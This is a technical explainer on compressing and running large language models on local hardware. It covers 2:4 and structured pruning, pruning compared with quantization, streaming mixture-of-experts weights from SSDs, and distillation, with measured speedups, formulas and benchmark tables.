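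The unpruned parts of a model limit the speedup further. If the pruned layers account for 80 per cent of the running time and become twice as fast, the whole model still needs 60 per cent of the original time, a speedup of 1.67 times. Unpruned parts also limit the memory saved. When Macko and Boža removed 90 per cent of the prunable weights in Llama 2 7B, its size fell from 13.59 GB to 2.67 GB, about a fifth of the original rather than a tenth. Part of the difference is the data that records the positions of the remaining weights, and the rest is the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, which Wanda doesn't prune.

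### Measured speedups

Most of the figures below come from *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, in which Qin (2026) timed both single layers and a whole model. Each row compares a pruned model or layer with an unpruned one at the same precision. The theoretical speedups are based only on the share of weights removed from the pruned layers. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Test | Hardware | Removed | Theoretical | Measured |
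|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 16-bit, generating text (Macko and Boža) | RTX 4090 | 50%, anywhere | 2.0 | 1.48 |
| Single layers, FP8 (Qin) | L40S | 2:4 | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| Single layers, FP8 | H100 | 2:4 | 2.0 | 1.42 |
| Single layers, FP8 | RTX PRO 6000 | 2:4 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8, reading prompts | H100 | 2:4 | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8, generating for one user | H100 | 2:4 | 2.0 | 1.18 |
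| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit, generating for one user | H100 | 2:4 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, FP8, generating (Lee and colleagues) | B200 | 25% of feed-forward weights | 1.33 | up to 1.2 |

Macko and Boža's result is the most relevant to people with gaming cards, since it was measured with one user on an RTX 4090. With half its weights pruned, Llama 2 7B took up 8.87 GB instead of 13.59 GB and generated 98.6 tokens per second instead of 66.5. At 90 per cent sparsity it generated 255 tokens per second, but pruning with Wanda makes a model of this size useless well before that point.

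On data-centre chips with faster memory, decoding the weights' positions can take longer than fetching the weights. Lu and colleagues found that, with 50 per cent of the weights removed, earlier programs for unstructured sparsity were all slower than ordinary multiplication on an H100. Their own program was faster than ordinary multiplication when generating text but slower when reading long prompts. It also cut peak memory for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model by about 21 per cent.

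Developers' claims for pruned models often include gains from quantization. In *2:4 Sparse Llama FP8*, Marques, Kurtić and colleagues (2024) advertised 1.7 times lower latency and 1.5 times higher throughput for a pruned Llama 3.1 8B quantized to FP8. Qin tested the same kind of model on an H100 and found similar gains, with the model running 1.72 times as fast as the 16-bit original for one user and 1.54 times as fast for 64. But an unpruned FP8 model was already 1.46 and 1.33 times as fast as the original. Neural Magic, which released the pruned model, also says 2:4 pruning halves model size, but Qin measured a fall from 15.0 to 9.3 GiB at 16 bits.

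### Retraining a 2:4 model

The pruned Llama in these tests, Sparse-Llama, owes its accuracy to retraining. Its developers trained it on 13 billion tokens after pruning while keeping the deleted weights at zero. Qin retrained another copy on one billion tokens and compared the two in FP8, using 250 maths problems from GSM8K:

| Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 6.36 | 55.2% |
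| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The two retrained models have almost the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems as the other. The training data also differed, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a pruned model with good perplexity may still reason badly. With 250 problems, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the better retrained model's apparent lead over the original may not be a real improvement.

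Nvidia's newest chips make retraining harder. For 4-bit weights, Blackwell's tensor cores require a stricter pattern that keeps two of the four neighbouring pairs in every eight weights. Sparse-Llama doesn't fit this pattern, and forcing it to fit ruins its accuracy. Qin's own version, retrained on a billion tokens, scored 13.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 46.0 per cent for the unpruned 4-bit model.

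### Removing heads, channels and layers

Structured pruning leaves a normal model with smaller matrices or fewer layers, so it needs no position data or special chip. *NIRVANA* (2025), which presents a method for removing neurons and attention heads, emphasises that this reduces both arithmetic and memory use.

The methods score whole parts of a model instead of single weights. One way is to average Wanda-style scores over a row or column. Layers are harder to score because the value of one depends on which others remain. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) estimates each layer's contribution as if it were a player on a team. Even careful pruning does considerable damage without retraining. In that study, removing six of the 32 layers of a 4-bit Llama 2 7B gave a perplexity of 18.6, compared with 14.9 after removing three.

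*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia pruned Nemotron-4 15B to 8 and 4 billion parameters, then retrained the resulting Minitron models by distillation to recover accuracy, using the original as the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B, which Nvidia had trained from scratch. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 75.2 for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 72 for Google's Gemma.

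According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the recipe to a Polish-language model, Minitron uses less than 3 per cent of the original training data, makes models two to four times smaller, and scores up to 16 per cent higher on MMLU than models of the same size trained from scratch. Part of this advantage may come from newer data or methods, since Nemotron-3 8B belongs to an earlier generation. The token count also excludes the training of the 15-billion-parameter original, so the recipe takes little computing only if a company already has a large model.

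For models of up to 15 billion parameters, the Minitron researchers recommend making layers narrower rather than removing them. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both cut to about 4 billion parameters, and found that the narrower version was more accurate overall than the one with fewer layers. The same study produced MN-Minitron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat others of its size on common benchmarks. Compressed models often have lower capability density, however, meaning that they perform worse than their parameter count would suggest.

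### Pruning and quantization at equal memory

Comparisons between pruning and quantization are fair only if they include the data recording which weights were kept. Qin points out that an earlier study, SLiM, found 4-bit weights with 2:4 pruning better than 2-bit weights. The pruned format appears to use 2 bits per weight, but it uses 3.1 once the positions and scales are included. In general, 2:4 pruning of weights with an even number of bits takes as much storage as keeping every weight at half that number of bits plus one. A pruned 8-bit model should therefore be compared with an unpruned 5-bit one.

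Qin compared such pairs on random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution and on the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the error in the model's layers after pruning, divided by the error of the best quantized format of about the same size.

| Bits per weight | 2:4 format | Error | Quantized format | Error | Ratio in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 and 8.1 | 16-bit | 36.4% | 8-bit | 0.6% | 13.3 |
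| 5.1 | 8-bit | 36.4% | 5-bit | 5.5% | 3.7 |
| 4.1 | 6-bit | 36.4% | 4-bit | 11.7% | 2.9 |
| 3.1 | 4-bit | 37.3% | 3-bit | 27.4% | 1.3 |

Adding bits hardly changes the error from pruning, because extra precision for the surviving weights can't restore the deleted ones. Quantization keeps every weight, and each added bit roughly halves its error. On random data, pruning would catch up only below 3 bits. *Pruning vs Quantization* (2023) had similarly found that unstructured pruning did better than quantization only when the model had to shrink to the equivalent of 2 or 3 bits per weight, where the loss of performance was too large for most uses.

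Quantization was also faster than 2:4 pruning in Qin's tests. On all three GPUs, unpruned FP8 layers ran faster than 2:4 layers at 16 bits, even though each method should in theory double the speed. 2:4 pruning was worth adding only once the weights were already at the lowest precision the chip supports.

For someone with a gaming card, quantizing a model to about 4 bits saves much more memory than pruning half its weights. At 4.3 bits per weight, Llama 2 7B would take up about 3.7 GB, less than half the 8.87 GB of the half-pruned version, and 4-bit rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Macko and Boža calculate that their format needs 60 per cent sparsity to match the memory savings of 8-bit weights. Pruning that much of a 7-billion-parameter Llama roughly doubled or tripled its perplexity, while quantization to 8 bits does almost no harm.

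Macko and Boža attribute the wide use of quantization to good support in software and chips, which makes its savings predictable. Support for pruned models has meanwhile shrunk. In 2026 the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, removed its code for 2:4 pruned models because few people used it.

Retraining could still make pruning useful for saving memory. With 4-bit weights, Sparse-Llama takes about 3.1 bits per weight and scored 58.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 54.0 for the unpruned 4-bit model. The difference is within the margin of error. Qin didn't test a 3-bit model that had received as much extra training, so it is unclear whether the score is due to pruning or to the retraining.

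Pruning may also help make specialised models. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, keeping those most useful for programming. Quantizing the full model to as few as 3 bits barely reduced its accuracy, so pruning had no advantage at those sizes. At sizes where the full model would have needed 2-bit weights, the pruned model at 4 to 5 bits did better on one programming test and about equally well on another. It generated text no faster than the full model because it still used the same number of parameters for each token.

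## Running models larger than the memory: mixture-of-experts and streaming from disk

A program can keep every expert instead of pruning some, and leave most of them in slower, cheaper storage until they are needed to process a token. In 2026, researchers and hobbyists used this method to run models with hundreds of billions of parameters on laptops and home PCs, mostly at fewer than 10 tokens per second.

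### How a router picks experts

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer adds a router, a small matrix that gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

layer output = g₁ × output of expert 1 + … + g_K × output of expert K

The routing weights g are the chosen experts' scores, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a layer has eight experts and runs two per token. If expert 3 scores 0.45, expert 7 scores 0.30 and the rest score less, the layer runs those two and adds their outputs with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The next layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to a different pair.

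Large models use a much smaller share of their experts for each token. *PagedMoE* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B runs 10 of the 512 experts in each layer, so a token uses 7.55 billion of the 386.55 billion parameters in its experts, or about 2 per cent. But the next token can be routed to any of the other experts, so all of them have to remain accessible.

### A model with 118 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active

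Laguna S 2.1 is a coding model from the AI company Poolside. Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1-NVFP4* (2026) reports that it has 117.6 billion parameters, 8.5 billion of them active for each token, and that its weights take up about 71 GB in a 4-bit format. The table compares it with a hypothetical dense model of the same size, assuming that all weights take the same average number of bits.

| | Dense model | Laguna S 2.1 |
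|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 71 GB | 71 GB |
| Parameters used per token | 117.6 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Operations per token | 235 billion | 17 billion |
| Weights read per token | 71 GB | 5.1 GB |

Routing cuts computation and memory traffic about 14-fold but doesn't reduce storage. The weights would fill the memory of three RTX 4090s, so Poolside recommends a machine with about 128 GB. Poolside measured 13 to 14 tokens per second on one such machine, Nvidia's DGX Spark, without speculative decoding, and attributed the limit to memory bandwidth. A dense model that reads 14 times as much data per token would generate only about one token per second.

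*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes the same effect on Apple's M4 Max, where a dense 70-billion-parameter model generates 8 to 12 tokens per second and gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, generates 40 to 60.

Inactive parameters add less to a model's capability than active ones, but they still help, partly because a model's total size affects how many facts it can store. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) lists 51.3 per cent for the dense Qwen3.6-27B and 44.9 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is larger but has only 3 billion active parameters.

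Some of the active parameters are the same for every token. The cloud company Vultr lists 10 of 256 experts per token for Laguna, plus a shared expert that always runs. The totals imply that about 4.1 billion parameters serve every token and the other 113.5 billion belong to the 256 experts, most of which any given token skips. The parameters used for every token fit on almost any graphics card, even at 16 bits each, and the rest can be stored elsewhere.

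### Offloading, step by step

Offloading means keeping part of a model outside the fastest memory. The nearest place is the computer's system memory (RAM), where the main processor can run an expert without first copying it to the graphics card. If RAM is too small as well, the experts can stay on a solid-state drive (SSD), with RAM as a cache for recently used ones. For each layer, the program then goes through these steps:

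1. It runs the attention part of the layer and the router, which are always in memory.
2. It checks which of the chosen experts are in the cache.
3. It starts reading the missing experts from the drive, and meanwhile runs the ones it already has.
4. It runs the missing experts as they arrive and adds up all the outputs.
5. It keeps the new experts in the cache and discards those that have gone unused for longest.

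The next layer's router needs this layer's output, so the program can only predict which experts to fetch next. Colibrì is a free program for streaming experts from disk, and its developers found that 71.6 per cent of the routing in the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was predictable one layer ahead.

### The speed limit

The share of expert data that the program finds in the cache is the hit rate. The drive has to supply the rest, so

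tokens per second ≤ drive bandwidth ÷ (expert bytes per token × (1 − hit rate))

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. It runs eight experts in each of 75 layers, and each takes up about 19 MB at 4 bits, which makes 11.4 GB per token. The formula gives these upper limits:

| Hit rate | Drive at 1 GB/s | 6 GB/s | 12 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 tokens/s | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
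| 90% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

If the router selected experts at random, the hit rate would equal the share of experts in the cache. Real routing is somewhat repetitive, and in Mixtral consecutive tokens use the same expert up to about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance, according to *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025).

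How much this helps varies a lot. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) cached 20 of the 60 experts in each layer and got hit rates of 33 to 44 per cent with existing methods. The lowest of these is what caching experts at random would give. With Qwen3.5-397B, Lin and colleagues got a much higher hit rate, 57 per cent, from a 24 GiB cache that held only about 13 per cent of the experts at 4 bits. Better rules for choosing which experts to keep can raise the rate further. *FlashMoE* (2026) uses a small learned model to choose them and reports an improvement of up to 51 per cent over standard rules.

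Speed depends on computing time as well as on the drive. Generating a token takes as long as the slower of reading and computing if the two overlap perfectly, and as long as both combined if they don't overlap at all. On a PC with an RTX 5090 and 64 GB of RAM, Lin and colleagues measured 177 milliseconds per token, including 87 spent waiting for the drive. Even an infinitely fast drive would only have about doubled the speed, from 5.7 tokens per second to about 11.

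The program PagedMoE reads less data by fetching fewer bits for experts that matter little to the current token. It stores the first bit of every weight in an expert together, then all the second bits, and so on up to eight. If two bits per weight are already in memory and a token needs four, the program fetches only the missing two. At an average of 2.5 bits per weight, Qwen3.5-397B ran at 8.9 tokens per second. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a standard 4-bit version, with 52.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond compared with 53.0. GLM-5.2 sped up from 1.6 to 2.6 tokens per second but lost more accuracy, scoring 90.5 per cent on GSM8K compared with 93.4 for an MXFP4 version.

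### GLM-5.2 on a laptop with 25 GB of memory

Streaming from disk attracted attention in March 2026. Flash-MoE, a program written for Apple computers, ran Qwen3.5-397B on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory at 4.4 tokens per second, according to *Zero Python, Zero Frameworks, 397 Billion Parameters* (2026). Willison (2026) reported the same model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a 128 GB Mac at about 1.7.

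Colibrì went further in fitting a large model into little memory. Its developer, Vincenzo Fornaro (vforno), described running GLM-5.2 on a 12-core laptop with 25 GB of RAM and no graphics card in *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*. The parts of the model that every token uses took up 9.9 GB of RAM, and the experts took up about 370 GB on the drive. At most 4 per cent of the experts could fit in the remaining memory, so the laptop had to read nearly all the experts each token needed from the drive. It generated 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second.

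GLM-5.2 runs faster on better hardware but remains slow. Colibrì's documentation lists 1.83 tokens per second on a computer with 128 GB of RAM, and about 9 tokens per second on a machine with six RTX 5090s that held every expert in memory. Another program, ds4, reached about 0.4 tokens per second on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card and 30 GB of RAM, according to *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf*.

Colibrì's contributors also ran models of different sizes on one PC with 62 GB of RAM, a 24 GB graphics card and two SSDs:

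| Model | Size of file | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 68 GB | 50.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 95 GB | 5.5–5.6 |
| Muse Spark Open | 176 GB | 1.55–1.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 202 GB | 0.63–0.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 594 GB | 0.35 |

The first model fits in the card's memory and RAM combined, but the second is slightly too large. The second runs at about a ninth of the speed, although the two models also differ in design. All five files use formats of roughly 1 or 2 bits, and quantizing a finished model that far often damages it seriously, so these speeds don't show that the models still perform as their developers intended.

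### Where the time went on a work laptop

In *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, Stevens (2026) used Colibrì to run a 150-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which another developer had made by pruning about half the experts. His laptop had 61 GB of RAM, an ordinary SSD and no graphics chip that the program could use. He expected the SSD to be the bottleneck.

| Generating 200 tokens | Time | Share |
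|---|---|---|
| Drive delivering data | under 11 s | 6% |
| Everything else | about 169 s | 94% |
| Total | about 180 s | 100% |

This works out to 1.11 tokens per second, and an infinitely fast drive would have raised it only to 1.18. The model is 84.7 GB, so a large share of it could stay in RAM. Stevens's finding that a faster drive helps little therefore shouldn't be extended to GLM-5.2 on a 25 GB laptop, where the drive supplies almost all the experts.

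The laptop was also far from its memory-bandwidth limit. Poolside lists 13 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which take up about 7 GB at 4 bits each. At 1.11 tokens per second, the laptop used less than 8 GB of weights per second, while Cai and colleagues measured at least 57 GB per second on phones. The processor or the software was probably the main constraint. Better software could therefore make this model considerably faster on the same machine. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* similarly reports that matrix arithmetic took 47 per cent of the time in a test on a computer with 128 GB of RAM.

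Stevens didn't test the quality of the model's answers. The one he reproduced contained a factual error about the model's own design.

### Edge0-145B: a vendor's claim of 80 tokens per second

The fastest reported result is from Edge0 (2026), which announced in November that its Edge0-145B model, with about 10 billion active parameters, generates more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop and needs at most 29 GB of memory. These figures come from the company's internal testing.

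Edge0 designed the model for streaming from the start. Each group of 64 experts shares two large matrices, and each expert adds only a small set of parameters. Frequently used experts stay in graphics memory, about 40 GB of experts stay in system memory, and 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on the drive. Together, these 88 GB come to 4.9 bits for each of the model's 145 billion parameters, so the parameter count apparently includes the vocabulary data, though each token needs very little of that data.

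There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. It's hard to see how 40 GB of experts in system memory is consistent with a 29 GB peak. The speed is also higher than the 40 to 60 tokens per second reported for gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max, even though Edge0-145B has twice as many active parameters. Speculative decoding, which Edge0 uses, could explain the difference. But Edge0 reports only about 24 tokens per second on a Mac mini for its own 8-billion-parameter model, which has just 1 billion active parameters and streams its experts from an SSD. Independent tests on a named laptop would show whether the figures are right.

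### What each speed is good for

Colibrì's installer uses 20 tokens per second as the threshold for text to appear smoothly. Apart from Edge0's claimed speed, no model that had to stream experts from a drive came close. At one token per second, conversation is painfully slow, but overnight work is possible. With its reasoning mode off, Laguna solved 71 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Multilingual, using an average of 23,000 tokens per task. Generating the tokens for an average task at one per second would take about six and a half hours.

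Harder tasks need many more tokens. On DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks, Poolside reports an average of 249,000 per attempt with reasoning on. The table shows how long generating that many would take at the speeds reported above. Other models might need more or fewer tokens for the same task.

| Model and machine | Tokens per second | Time for 249,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Edge0-145B, laptop (vendor's claim) | 80 | 52 minutes |
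| Laguna S 2.1, DGX Spark, all in memory | 13.5 | 5.1 hours |
| Qwen3.5-397B, PC with 64 GB (Lin and colleagues) | 8.9 | 7.8 hours |
| GLM-5.2, same PC | 2.6 | 26 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, pruned, laptop with 61 GB (Stevens) | 1.1 | 2.6 days |
| GLM-5.2, laptop with 25 GB (Colibrì) | 0.05–0.1 | 29–58 days |

A task of this length takes about five hours on the DGX Spark, but would take more than two weeks at any speed below about 0.2 tokens per second. A task of a million tokens would take that long at speeds below about 0.8. By this measure, GLM-5.2 on the 25 GB laptop works as a demonstration but is too slow to be a useful agent. A PC with 64 GB of RAM and a fast drive can finish such a task in about a day.

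These times don't include reading the prompt, and agents read a lot of code and other text. Different tokens need different experts. If each token used a random 8 of a layer's 256 experts, a hundred tokens would together need about 96 per cent of them. The program therefore has to fetch nearly the whole model for each long stretch of text, which takes about a minute for GLM-5.2 even at 6 GB per second. On the PC in Colibrì's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash read prompts at about 17.5 tokens per second, so it would take about 48 minutes to read 50,000 tokens of code before it began to write.

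Streaming also uses more electricity. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025) calculates that streaming can increase the energy per token by up to about 12 times for models such as DeepSeek-R1, because reading a bit from an SSD takes much more energy than reading it from memory.

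## Distillation experiments: what a student gains from a stronger teacher, and where it stops

Distillation passes some of the ability of a large model, the teacher, to a student model small enough to run at full speed on a small computer. When a good teacher is available, the student usually needs less data and computing to reach a given level than it would through ordinary training. But a student that only imitates its teacher rarely overtakes it, and a better teacher sometimes produces a worse student.

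### What the teacher's probabilities add

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Ordinary training looks only at the token that actually came next in the text:

ordinary loss = −ln(student's probability for the actual next token)

Distillation replaces that single right answer with the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary:

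distillation loss = −τ² × sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))

The training code divides both models' logits by a temperature, τ, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three words has to continue "For breakfast he drank a cup of", and the next word in the training text is "coffee".

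| | coffee | tea | sand | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.49 |

Student B gives "sand" a higher probability than "tea", but its ordinary loss is the same as Student A's because both give "coffee" 60 per cent. Its distillation loss is twice Student A's. Ordinary training would eventually correct this error, but only after many similar sentences, some of them ending in "tea", while the teacher's probabilities provide the same information in a single example.

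A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At τ = 2, the teacher's probability for "coffee" falls to 52 per cent and its probability for "sand" rises to nearly 7 per cent, so unlikely words have more influence on the student. A higher temperature also makes the corrections smaller, which the factor τ² offsets.

Storing the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each token of text needs about 400 kB, and a trillion tokens need about 400,000 TB. Developers therefore run the teacher alongside the student, or store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

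### Teacher-written text and on-policy distillation

A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as if they were ordinary text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to work by Kim and Rush in 2016 and describes it as the dominant baseline. The method works even if the two models have different vocabularies. It requires only the teacher's text, and companies that sell access to a model usually provide little more than that.

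Its weakness is that the student practises only on the teacher's text. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and it has never learned how to recover from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher grade the student's attempts:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
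3. Training lowers the student's probability for tokens that the teacher considers less likely, and raises it for those that the teacher considers more likely.
4. The student writes new answers with its updated weights, and the process repeats.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) credits a method called MiniLLM with bringing this to language models. MiniLLM minimises a quantity known as the reverse KL divergence:

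mismatch = sum over all tokens of student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

In the breakfast example, the mismatch is 0.04 for Student A and 1.14 for Student B, almost entirely because of "sand". Another method, GKD, mixes text from the student with text from other sources, such as the teacher.

Like reinforcement learning (RL), on-policy distillation trains a model on its own attempts. But RL on maths problems typically gives one grade, for the final answer, while the teacher in distillation grades every token. A 10,000-token solution therefore gets 10,000 grades instead of one.

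### When distillation beats ordinary training

The largest controlled study comes from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They combined three sets of experiments:

| | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the student | Six, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters | Many sizes, at four main computing budgets |
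| Varying the teacher | Many sizes, at four computing budgets | Four, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters |
| Varying both | Ten | Five sizes, each with at least four amounts of text |

The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which gave the best results. The researchers then fitted a formula, which in simplified form is:

student loss = teacher loss + difficulty × (A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β)^γ

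The difficulty term grows as the teacher gets better. The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1 per cent. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, even if one was a large model with little training and the other a small model with a lot.

If a good teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of data or computing, and that amount grows with the student's size. Beyond it, ordinary training gives the better student. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training with the same total computing always gives a better result. Training a teacher is worthwhile when it serves many students or has other uses, as a company's flagship model does.

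Even when the teacher already exists, running it can take more computing than training the student. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes roughly two. Training a student with 1 billion parameters therefore takes about 6 billion operations per token, and running a teacher with 8 billion parameters adds about 16 billion, for a total of 22 billion. Ordinary training could cover about 3.7 times as much text with the same computing.

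Ordinary training eventually produces a better model than distillation because the model learns from the text itself, whereas a distilled model picks up its teacher's errors. On this evidence, distillation helps a small model more quickly reach a level that it could also reach without a teacher, given enough text.

That conclusion may not extend to every skill. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well models predict web pages, which contain few long, careful solutions to hard problems. A teacher that has learned to reason can write millions of such solutions. Results with released models also vary. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Minitron among the model families that distillation improved, but they also cite a 2024 study in which distillation produced worse models than ordinary training.

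### The capacity gap

In the formula, a better teacher lowers the loss that the student is trying to match but also makes it harder to match. If the first effect lowers the student's loss by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.15, the student ends up 0.05 worse. Busbridge and colleagues observed this reversal, known as the capacity gap, in their experiments. The better the teacher was, the further the student's probabilities were from the teacher's, and eventually the student stopped benefiting.

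An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues consider this a special case. In their results, the capacity gap depends on how well each model can learn, which depends on training as well as size. A small student that trains on more text can therefore make use of a better teacher.

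Later tests found similar limits in other settings. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which small models trained on long chains of reasoning from strong teachers did worse than models trained in simpler ways. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the quality of the training signals from different teachers. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the best teacher was a copy of the student that could see a correct solution. Its signal scored two to three times higher than those of separate, larger teachers. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter teacher did best on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. These scores measure only the training signal, so they don't show how much better the finished students would be.

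Developers can work around the capacity gap by training a medium-sized model on the large one and using it to teach the small one, or by choosing a different teacher for each question. It is also unclear how much the gap matters in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual tests reflect the choices developers face. A student can learn less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one and still perform far better than it did before distillation.

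### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two main ways of teaching a small model to reason, using Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In one experiment, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning (RL) for more than 10,000 steps. In the other, it trained the model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and used no RL.

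| Score, per cent | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model was well ahead on three of the four tests and came fairly close to a teacher about 20 times its size. DeepSeek concluded that small models would need enormous amounts of computing to learn by RL alone and might still not match distillation. But the comparison leaves out the computing used to train R1, and RL methods for small models were new at the time.

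Alibaba made a more closely matched comparison later that year in its *Qwen3 Technical Report*. It started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teacher-written text, then continued in two ways:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | |
| RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

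On-policy distillation gave better scores for about a tenth of the computing, again without counting the cost of the teacher.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that this advantage depends on the teacher. The study used RL to improve two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used each as a teacher. The larger one gave significantly worse guidance. The study's explanation is that a teacher helps only if its token-by-token grades distinguish the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. A strong teacher may solve problems so differently from the student that it marks down steps that lead to the right answer. RL avoids this because it checks only whether the answer is correct.

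### Muse Glimmer: a current example

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model for tasks that involve using software tools. Meta's documentation for the compressed version, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists 29.6 billion parameters, including 1.8 billion for processing images. The model is dense, not a mixture of experts.

Meta's documentation calls the teacher Muse Spark without giving a version. According to Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, it was version 1.2. Meta released that version's weights in October, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token.

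| | Muse Spark Open | Muse Glimmer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 816 billion | 29.6 billion | 28 times |
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 29.6 billion | 1.4 times |

Distillation therefore greatly reduced the memory needed but reduced the computing per token by less than a third. For the same reason, the teacher needed little computing for its size. By the same rough count of operations, running it on each token would have increased the computing needed to train the student by only about half.

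The training had three stages. IT-Online reproduces Meta's description of the first two, and Verdict summarises all three.

- **Pre-training:** Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's probabilities, on a mixture of data similar to the teacher's.
- **Mid-training:** Meta used longer texts, more examples of tool use and more detailed reasoning, along with data that no model had generated.
- **Post-training:** Meta combined training on example answers with on-policy distillation and RL, covering general tasks, reasoning, programming and tool use.

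Meta used a teacher from the beginning, while DeepSeek started with a finished small model and added reasoning to it. Meta also used both RL and distillation.

The smaller compressed version of the language model takes up 16.8 GB. The image part adds 1.4 GB, and the draft model for speculative decoding adds 1.6 GB. The KV cache is small because only 13 of the 52 layers attend to the whole text, and each has just two key-value heads. At two bytes per number, the cache for 131,072 tokens takes up about 1.8 GB. The total is 21.6 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card.

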